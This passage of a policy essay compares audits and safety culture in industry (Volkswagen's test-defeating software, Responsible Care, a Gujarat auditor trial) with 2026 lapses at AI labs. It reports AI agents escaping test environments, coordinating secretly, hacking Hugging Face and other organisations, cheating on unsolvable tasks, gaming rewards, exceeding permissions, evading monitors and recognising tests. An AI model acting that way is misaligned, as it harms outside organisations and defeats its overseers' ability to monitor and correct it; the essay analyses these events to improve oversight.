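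The sociologist Susan Silbey argued in 2009 that talk of safety culture can hide differences in power and resources. If investigators blame an accident on attitudes, they may overlook who set the schedule, who cut the budget and who could safely say no. *Unsafe at any AUC* repeats her warning that engineers tend to treat culture as something they can install. The paper adds that an organisation must agree beforehand that certain concerns will be decisive, so that people don't have to win the same argument each time. Appointing an official critic does not solve this, because experiments have found that dissent has little effect when everyone knows the dissenter is only playing a part.

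NASA's history supports Silbey's argument. The Columbia board listed years of tight budgets, schedule pressure and the lack of an agreed national vision for spaceflight among the causes of the accident. BST could teach managers to listen better, but it could not give the shuttle programme more money or an easier schedule. The board expected NASA's staff to resist its recommendations, and it had no power to enforce them once it had reported.

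Reason was more optimistic. In a passage that the Boeing panel quotes, he thought that people could build a safety culture from practical measures, and that sudden conversions after an accident seldom last. On this view, structure can help create culture. A welder who has to sign for every joint may come to think of an unsigned joint as unfinished. SUBSAFE fits this account best, though Sullivan's testimony includes no measurements of what the Navy's welders thought before and after 1963. Boeing is less encouraging, since it had adopted Reason's model and the panel still found its use of the model inadequate and confusing. But Reason expected a culture to develop gradually, and Boeing had had only about five years.

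We can't tell from these cases how much culture matters on its own, because the organisations with the best records changed other things at the same time. Davis-Besse allows a rough comparison. Its owner had the same regulator, INPO inspections and liability law as the owners of other American plants, yet most owners of similar reactors checked their nozzles on time. National rules and incentives therefore can't explain why Davis-Besse was worse. Local norms might explain it, but so might the company's finances or a few bad managers.

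The evidence is clearer on how an organisation's structure can help when norms weaken. Standards slipped at both NASA and the Navy in the 1980s, but only the Navy had an independent office that could stop the work.

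## Do audits work only in companies that care about safety?

When auditors found careless work on the Navy's submarines in the 1980s, the Navy corrected it. Manheim worries about companies whose managers would rather not hear what an auditor has found. On a strict reading of his argument, auditing such a company is wasted effort, because its staff will deceive the auditor or do as little as possible. Some of the best evidence on this concerns pollution, because outsiders can measure emissions from chimneys and exhaust pipes and compare them with what the company reported.

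### Software that recognised the test

Manheim's example is carmakers that cheated on emissions tests. In 2006, Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, which are harmful exhaust gases. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would buy, so they wrote software to cheat on the tests. Regulators tested cars on rollers, following a published sequence of speeds. When the software detected that sequence, it kept emissions within the limit. On the road, it cut back the emissions controls, and the car produced up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, covering model years 2009 to 2016.

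Prosecutors charged six Volkswagen executives and employees, alleging that staff disagreed about the project at a meeting and that the head of engine development let it continue knowing that only the software would get the cars through the tests. In 2012, parts began to fail in some cars, and engineers suspected that the test mode was straining the exhaust system. They explained the software to two senior managers, who allegedly encouraged them to keep hiding it. The engineers later improved the software's ability to recognise tests by having it check the angle of the steering wheel. These were accusations, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty* reports that one engineer, Liang, admitted in his plea agreement that he had helped build the software in order to cheat.

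Volkswagen partly blamed its own norms. DW's *VW releases internal probe findings* (2015) reports that the company's chief executive attributed the scandal to individual misconduct, flawed processes and a "willingness in some departments to ignore the rules". This explanation suited the company, which maintained that a few people had started the cheating without involving top management. But the six people charged included a former member of the Volkswagen brand's management board.

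Goodman's *Why Volkswagen Cheated* reports that the company's chairman said the engineers eventually found a way to meet the limits but chose to go on cheating. If this is true, an impossible target cannot explain why the cheating continued. Tolerance of rule-breaking might explain it, but so might the cost of complying or the fear that a sudden change would expose the earlier fraud. A single company cannot show whether its norms or its incentives mattered more, because another carmaker under the same pressure might have done the same.

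Regulators' laboratory tests missed Volkswagen's cheating for about five years. In March 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements showing that some Volkswagens polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. California's air regulator questioned the company and tested the cars itself. Volkswagen's staff gave it misleading data and innocent-sounding explanations for more than 18 months, and the company later admitted destroying documents, but the regulators still uncovered the cheating.

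The Volkswagen case is good evidence that a company can defeat a test it can predict. It does little to show that outside checks need a willing company, because outsiders caught Volkswagen while it was actively deceiving them. They used a measurement the software wasn't built to fool. The settlement required Volkswagen to start testing its cars on the road with the same type of equipment.

### A promise without inspectors

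The American chemical industry tried to spread better norms without audits. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry was also losing public support, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. All the association's members, about 180 firms by the late 1990s, had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

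The codes set no limits on pollution. Each firm chose its own targets, graded its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the firm had to verify the report, and the association had not expelled any member for falling short. A board member of the association called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". An AI lab that sets its own thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them works under much the same arrangement.

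Responsible Care could still have worked by embarrassing executives who lagged behind their peers, teaching them better methods at the association's workshops, or changing how they saw pollution. To find out whether it did, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with other chemical firms between 1990 and 1996. They weighted each factory's emissions by toxicity and measured its performance by how far those emissions differed from the amount predicted for a factory of its size and type.

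Members of the programme started with worse records than comparable firms and then improved more slowly. The difference in improvement disappeared when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, but that method can detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the period. They are therefore cautious about saying the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not make members improve faster than non-members. Members may also have seemed to pollute more at the start because they reported their emissions more accurately.

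The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members kept improving at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing attention to the firms outside it.

This result supports Manheim's fear that firms will adopt a standard on paper and carry on as before. But it also casts doubt on his remedy, because the programme's leaders tried to spread norms without audits to back them up. King and Lenox contrast the programme with INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, which was backed by a regulator, the NRC. INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

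By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in reforming the industry's self-regulation programme. He adds that the more successful programmes of this kind often use third parties to check compliance.

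Some firms keep their promises to police themselves. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Sites were more likely to keep these promises when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep them.

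The finding about poor records is some of the best support for the milder reading of Manheim's argument, which is that safety measures achieve more in firms that already behave well. The finding about surveillance suggests that such firms also need watching. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

They also found that sites were more likely to keep a promise they had made without an explicit threat of punishment. Threats may weaken people's own motives for complying. Or the firms that volunteered may have always meant to comply, while the others promised only to avoid a penalty. Either way, a safety pledge that an AI lab makes to head off a law deserves less trust than one it makes unprompted.

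### Auditors whom the plants could not choose

Unlike the Volkswagen and Responsible Care cases, a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when somebody improves the audit without trying to change the company. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution in its smoke and wastewater. On paper the rules are strict. An auditor who files false reports can lose certification, and the state's pollution regulator can close a plant that breaks its limits.

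A plant could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were probably inventing them. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it hardly used them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants.

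- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use him.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the fund paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 50% more per audit than the least accurate quarter.

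Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the other plants, whose auditors were not expecting it. For soot and dust, these auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was obeying the law. Where the researchers had changed the arrangement, about 5% did, which is roughly 80% lower.

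Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants they were randomly assigned to. Pierce and Snyder similarly compared the same inspector at different garages, but here the researchers had assigned the arrangements at random, so the arrangement itself must have changed what the firms reported.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new audits. A difference of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre on a test of how much oxygen wastewater uses up as it breaks down. The legal limit on that test was 30 milligrams per litre, but plants that did not send their wastewater on for further treatment averaged 191.

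Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so plants slightly over it had little reason to change. The dirtiest plants had good reason to worry, since about a tenth of the plants had their electricity or water cut off in the year before the trial.

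The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting. The estimate depends partly on a few comparison plants with very high readings, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme values. Water pollution clearly fell, but air pollution may not have.

The researchers in this trial changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work, but nobody tried to persuade plant managers to care about pollution. Both the auditors and the plants behaved better. The strict reading of Manheim's argument is therefore false, at least for pollution in Gujarat. The researchers did not ask managers about their values, so some may have come to care more about pollution during the trial, but if so, the audits caused that change.

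This success had limits. Plants still knew in advance when the auditor was coming, so they could clean up for the day, much as Volkswagen's software cut emissions during tests. Roughly three in ten plants filed no audit each year, and the new arrangement did not change that. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show which ones mattered, although reported pollution jumped just as the payments for accuracy began, which suggests that the money helped. Two years may also have been too short for plants to work out how to bribe their new auditors.

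### What would an auditor need to see in an AI lab?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which independent experts use confidential information to check AI companies' claims about safety and security. Most outside assessors now work from public information and products that anybody can use. A company that grants more access can strongly influence what assessors examine, when they examine it and what they publish. Readers may be unable to tell whether anybody softened the published results or left out worse ones.

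Under the proposal, auditors would see the inside of the models, how the company trained them and how it divided its computing power. They would also read records of how managers made safety decisions and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a model can do harm before release.

This access would help with the failures in the earlier example of a lab rushing to release a model on a Friday. An auditor with access to the model could run the test herself and get a higher score than the one the team leader filed. To discover that a reviewer had signed a ninety-page report without reading it, she would have to check when he received it and ask him what he had found. Records can show when he signed it, but she would need honest answers for the rest.

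Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, which indicate how much trust to place in an audit. The lowest matches the best current audits, which rely heavily on what the company tells the auditors and mainly cover a particular system. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, requires auditors to have more access to confidential information and to examine the whole company. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

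AI auditors are therefore in a weaker position than the engineering colleges in Gujarat, which could take their own samples of smoke and water. For now, anyone who audits an AI lab has to take some of its statements on trust. Manheim's argument is strongest here, because an auditor's findings depend more on the staff's honesty when she can measure less for herself.

The proposal does address the weakness that Volkswagen exploited. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of confirming results on tests the company picked, and would protect those measures against gaming. For example, a lab that knew the exact questions in a test for dangerous abilities could train its model to fail those questions without removing the ability.

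### Who pays, and who checks the auditor?

The Gujarat trial suggests that who pays the auditor matters a great deal. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to AI companies, and people to wait before moving between a company and its auditor. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Under these proposals, labs would have more influence over their auditors than the plants had in the trial, where plants neither chose nor paid their auditors.

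Random assignment of auditors would be harder to arrange for AI labs than for the plants in the trial, where 42 audit firms were available for 473 plants in the first year. There are only a few leading labs, and few people outside them have the expertise to examine their models. An auditor who offends one lab could lose much of her income. A lab could also reasonably object if the auditor assigned to it had just come from a rival.

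Repeating some of the auditor's work looks easier. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same version of a model, without telling the auditor beforehand which ones. Brundage and colleagues do not describe this exact check, but they want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund published studies of how good the audits are. They also want a body, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants who audit American public companies, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The second team would have to work quickly, because companies keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks, and think that an audit's findings should lapse once their assumptions no longer hold.

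The regulator is the hardest part of the trial to copy. Accurate reports alone would not have given the dirtiest plants a reason to clean up, but these reports went to a regulator that could cut off a plant's power. For AI companies, Brundage and colleagues mainly suggest commercial pressure, such as audit requirements in government contracts. If nobody can penalise a lab for what an auditor finds, the lab's response will depend on whether its managers care, as Manheim expects. A law with penalties would be one remedy, and it would not require the culture to change first.

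So far this is a proposal based on experience in other industries, and nobody has tested it on AI labs in a trial like the one in Gujarat. Some of the contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* also work for METR and Apollo Research, organisations that assess AI models and might gain work if such audits became common.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it was committed to embedding outside assessors in its safety work. It was finalising contracts with them and would announce the details within weeks, according to the Financial Express. The Gujarat trial suggests that an assessor whom OpenAI chooses, pays and can dismiss will have some of the same reasons to be lenient as the auditors whom the plants hired. The assessors will be more independent if their contracts let them publish findings without OpenAI's approval and provide for somebody else to check a sample of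 their work.

OpenAI made this statement while defending its dismissal of three safety researchers the week before. It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had not punished them for raising concerns. The researchers deny mishandling information and wrote in an open letter that their former colleagues no longer know what they may discuss with outside experts. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had spoken to outside safety evaluators during the investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. He believed OpenAI's rules allowed these conversations.

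Whoever is right about the dismissals, this kind of uncertainty would make an embedded assessor less useful. An auditor in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions without asking the plant's workers to risk anything. An assessor who needs to know why a team shortened a test has to ask the people who were there, and they may keep quiet if they think they could be fired for talking to her. OpenAI could reduce that fear by stating in the contracts what its staff may tell assessors without first asking a manager.

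## How well have AI labs kept their own safety rules?

Most of what outsiders know about how AI labs follow their safety rules comes from the labs themselves. The rest comes from journalists, assessors invited by the labs, and organisations that found AI agents in their systems. These sources describe steps that labs skipped or shortened, a pledge that Anthropic rewrote, carelessness behind the hacking incidents of 2026, and several times when a lab gave up time or money for safety.

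### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The White House set up no way to check whether they did. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point on a question if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes.

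The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything, and a company may guard its weights well but not say how, because the details would help a thief. High scores are just as hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues left out press reports, leaks and outside analysis, so each company controlled its own score by deciding what to publish. OpenAI's score, for example, could not reflect a Washington Post report in July 2024 that the company had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied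 that it had not cut corners, though it accepted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

Wang and colleagues want companies to publish evidence that others can verify. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic updated its web page on how it meets its voluntary commitments and began searching its records for hacking incidents it had missed.

### Shorter tests and missing reports

The argument about rushed testing returned in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI said automation had made its testing faster. That month it also released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the document that normally describes a model's safety tests, and told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, called that first release experimental,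 and published its equivalent document some weeks later.

In these cases, the labs accepted the main facts but did not accept that they had broken a rule. They could do this because they themselves decide which models count as frontier and which releases count as experiments. Mulloy had a similar power over NASA's launch constraint.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the second *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often recognise when they are being tested. This is a reason to expect good testing to take longer, though automated tests may be as thorough as slower ones. To judge whether OpenAI had become more efficient or less careful, an outsider would need to know which tests it had dropped and why.

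### Lapses under the frameworks

Labs' own reports contain clearer lapses. Anthropic uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025, when it first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the filters did not run on its contractors' chats. Anthropic admitted this in a Risk Report published on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and that it went back and raised its rating of the risk, but to no higher than "low".

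This looks like an oversight rather than a shortcut, since Anthropic had little to gain from leaving the filters off. Contractors are also a smaller group than the public. But the company had a written rule, sincerely believed that everybody was following it, and told its customers and the government that it had this safeguard. For eleven months, its internal checks failed to reveal that part of the safeguard was missing.

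A second case concerns the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's rules for AI systems that speed up AI research, which might improve faster than people can make them safe. In the August report, Anthropic rated the danger from automated research as low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in a personal comment, saying that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been passed (quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

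Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy. He also admitted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" of METR's work, which makes it harder for others to check. He said this was because the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

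METR said only that a crossing was plausible, which is not enough to call this a broken rule. But the disagreement does show that a threshold does little to constrain a lab when informed people can disagree about whether the same models have crossed it.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. It would now not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. People disagree about whether dropping the pledge was reasonable, though nobody disputes that it was dropped.

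The argument for the change is that a pause by one company may not make anybody safer. If Anthropic stopped while a less careful rival continued, the rival would build the same dangerous model a few months later, and Anthropic would have less influence over how the industry handled it. Anthropic has since argued that slowing the whole field requires coordination between companies and governments, and says it would welcome a verifiable mechanism for this.

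However, a pledge to pause matters most when a rival is close behind, because a company with a long lead can be careful without falling behind. The new condition removes the pledge when it would be hardest to keep. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is. And if every lab reasons in the same way, none of them will stop, even if they would all prefer to.

The February change looks like normalised deviance by the test Barkett and colleagues proposed, since the rule became looser and the exception is about competitors. But Anthropic changed its rule openly and gave a reason, so this was closer to a calculated decision. Whether the decision was right depends on what rivals would have done during a pause, which nobody can observe.

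The rewriting also had a benefit. The new policy relies on regular Risk Reports and public goals, and one of those reports revealed the missing bioweapon filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and notes that many need company-wide effort. But it is easier to miss a goal without consequences than to break a pledge to stop. The change also makes it harder to compare labs by counting broken rules, because a company that removes a demanding rule can no longer break it.

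### How OpenAI missed the signs before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack computer systems. Some of the agents left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. It gives its own account of what went wrong in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

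OpenAI's staff came across the problem three times before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it should have had no access, and exchanging messages with other agents when they were all supposed to work alone. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.

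On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, responders discovered that agents had also taken control of it. The responders repaired the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet realise that agents were communicating with one another or why this mattered.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on the 16th, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked it whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own network on the 19th, connected it with the breach on the 20th and told Hugging Face the same day. OpenAI gave notice quickly once it knew, but by then the attack had been over for a week and Hugging Face had already found it.

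OpenAI does not dispute that its staff missed warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes from the technical report that they did. OpenAI gives two main organisational causes.

The first is a gap in supervision. OpenAI already had software that scanned its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It ran on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

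The second is confusion about who should act. OpenAI now plans to specify which kinds of behaviour staff must report, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This rule puts the burden of proof back on the people who want to continue. On 27 June, the staff on call seem to have needed a reason to stop, as Thiokol's engineers did before Challenger's launch.

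Including some impossible tasks in the hacking test was a more ordinary mistake that made things worse. They were among the 198 tasks, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for ways to cheat, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another came from this unsolved group. Checking that every task could be solved might have seemed like a minor matter of quality.

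### What the outside investigators could examine

The findings about OpenAI's organisation come almost entirely from OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies or the earlier incidents in training, and they published without having seen OpenAI's report.

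Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) highlights the narrow period OpenAI set. Wijk and colleagues explain that this period formally began on 26 June, but that nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. They therefore say little about why staff let the test continue on 27 June, the decision that would reveal most about OpenAI's norms.

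The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They also admit that worry about discouraging other labs from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stand by their conclusions. That admission is unusually frank, but investigators who need the next lab's permission have a reason to be gentle even when they aren't paid.

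In October, METR and Redwood reported that an earlier pilot review had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

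### The incidents that Anthropic found late

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during three hacking tests. The outside firm that built the tests had left an internet connection open by mistake, although the models had been told they had none.

Anthropic accepts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the set-up of the test environment. For most tests, it reviewed only a sample of the records, and only afterwards. Earlier in the year, it had moved many of its staff onto a company-wide security effort, but that effort overlooked tests, especially those run by other firms. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the July incidents, which is true in the sense that nobody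 broke through it. But Anthropic had chosen the outside firm and supplied the models with their safeguards off, and it did not make sure that the environment was closed.

The same post describes problems in Anthropic's training. By spring 2026, the company was producing training exercises faster than it could check them. Its software flagged some as faulty, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Anthropic had also accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning in a fraction of training runs. It tries hard to avoid this because doing so could teach a model to hide its thinking. The company suspects that flawed exercises contributed to the incidents but has not proved it.

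This is the clearest account of production pressure in either lab's disclosures. Reviewers who face a growing number of warnings, many of them false, will tend to dismiss some that are true. Even reviewers who care about safety can end up treating the checks as a formality.

Anthropic's first search for incidents missed some tests. The company came across them in August while gathering records for METR, and found a fourth break-in that had gone unnoticed since January. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, in which it had called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models ignored considerable evidence that they were not in a simulation, and that it should not have made such strong claims based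 on what they wrote.

Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, had already complained that Anthropic had withheld its logs and failed to answer most of his questions fully, including whether the three incidents were the only ones (Casar, 2026). He pointed out that the earliest had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic had assured him that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incidents, and he replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this without the logs.

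Anthropic later released the full record of the worst incident and tested its safeguards against the original three incidents. The filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three. But one of its newer monitors would have missed the worst one, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to also treat everything as simulated. Anthropic disclosed this result, which a company that only wanted to reassure people would probably have left out.

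Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected by the four break-ins. Other cases emerged later in the autumn. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Claude had sent a false tip to the police about a murder and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Anthropic considered these cases less serious and said they had done little harm. The US administration then told AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents and put things right. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

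### A blind spot that both labs shared

OpenAI and Anthropic both protected the models they offered to customers more carefully than the models they were testing. Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy think tank, says in *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) that labs often run models internally without the usual safeguards, and that this may have contributed to some of the recent incidents. He did not name a specific case, but both companies have acknowledged that safeguards were off during the tests.

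Switching off the filters that block hacking made sense, because a test with them on would have measured the filters and not the model. That does not explain why nobody was watching closely or why an internet connection was open. The simplest explanation is that people at both labs thought danger began when a model reached the public. Schein would call this an underlying assumption, a kind of belief that surveys seldom detect.

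Two rival labs made much the same mistake at about the same time, which suggests that it came from how the industry thinks about risk and not only from a few careless people. Other explanations are possible. Monitoring every test costs money and takes computing power, and the labs may have protected customers first because customers can sue or leave. The agents had also only recently become capable of causing this kind of damage.

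### When safety cost the labs something

Both companies also stopped profitable or prestigious work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training of the models it planned to release and moved staff to safety and security. On 26 August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, and OpenAI said the delays had come at significant cost. It restarted the run two days later, according to its *Path to Astra*.

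OpenAI paused training in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was its second pause in three months. During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents try to escape from its test environments. The agents succeeded in some cases, and OpenAI fixed the faults they found. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

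OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to a late-September Reuters report that cited the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model reportedly did not reliably stay within its permissions. Outsiders have not seen the test results and cannot tell how much income OpenAI gave up.

Anthropic paused outside firms' hacking tests of its unreleased models, and paused its own tests for a shorter time. It also suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the tests have restarted under new rules for outside firms. The firms must check that a test environment is closed before they begin, confirm that every task is solvable, and have a monitor that can end the test.

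Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to security and says most of this work took place before the July incidents, although ITPro presents the transfer as news. Anthropic also accepted two other setbacks before July. In February, it discarded three days of training on one of its most advanced models after noticing that the model had learned to game its rewards. In April, it stopped all changes to its training exercises for about a month while it rebuilt the system that checked them. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the exercises as faulty and put them back only after repairs.

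Anthropic made these earlier decisions before any public scandal, so fear of bad publicity is a less likely explanation. Self-interest could also explain them, because a model that learns to cheat in training is a worse product, and a company that cared only about sales might have fixed the exercises too. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that had embarrassed it, and OpenAI describes them as responses to those incidents, not as steps its framework required.

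How much such pauses reveal about a lab's culture depends on what the lab gave up by pausing and what it would have done otherwise. They at least show that labs under heavy competitive pressure can stop for days or weeks. Anthropic did so after it had dropped its pledge to pause, so a lab can do more than its written rules require, as well as less.

### The most open lab may look the worst

Suppose two labs each have ten serious lapses in a year. One searches its records, finds eight and publishes them all. The other never searches and publishes only the one that a customer noticed. A count of published lapses would make the first lab look eight times as careless, though it may well have the better safety culture. The White House study had the opposite bias, because companies lost points for not disclosing information.

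Most of the reported lapses from 2026 come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which published long accounts of their failures. This isn't evidence that other labs had fewer, because a lab that hasn't looked for lapses may not know about them. Anthropic discovered its own break-ins only when it went looking.

A company has little reason to invent failures, so its admissions are fairly good evidence that the failures happened, but weaker evidence of what caused them. Both labs have attributed their incidents mainly to missing safeguards, faulty training and unclear procedures, all of which they can fix without blaming a manager or changing a deadline. Neither lab describes staff who knowingly rigged a test or hid a result. But anyone who had done that would try to keep it out of the company's report, so the lack of such accounts is only weak evidence that it didn't happen.

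Outside reviews could correct some of this if labs allowed reviewers to study decisions as well as models. The terms of such reviews have varied a good deal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR's agreement for investigating the break-ins runs for at least eight weeks and permits Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. This agreement is more promising, because the remaining questions about norms are mostly about what people thought at the time.

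For example, the OpenAI staff who let the test continue on 27 June may have believed that stopping it would annoy their colleagues, had no authority to stop it, or looked at the evidence and honestly judged the danger to be small. Each explanation fits the published timeline, and each would call for a different remedy. Only current or former OpenAI staff could say which is right.

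## Can staff at AI labs raise safety concerns and be heard?

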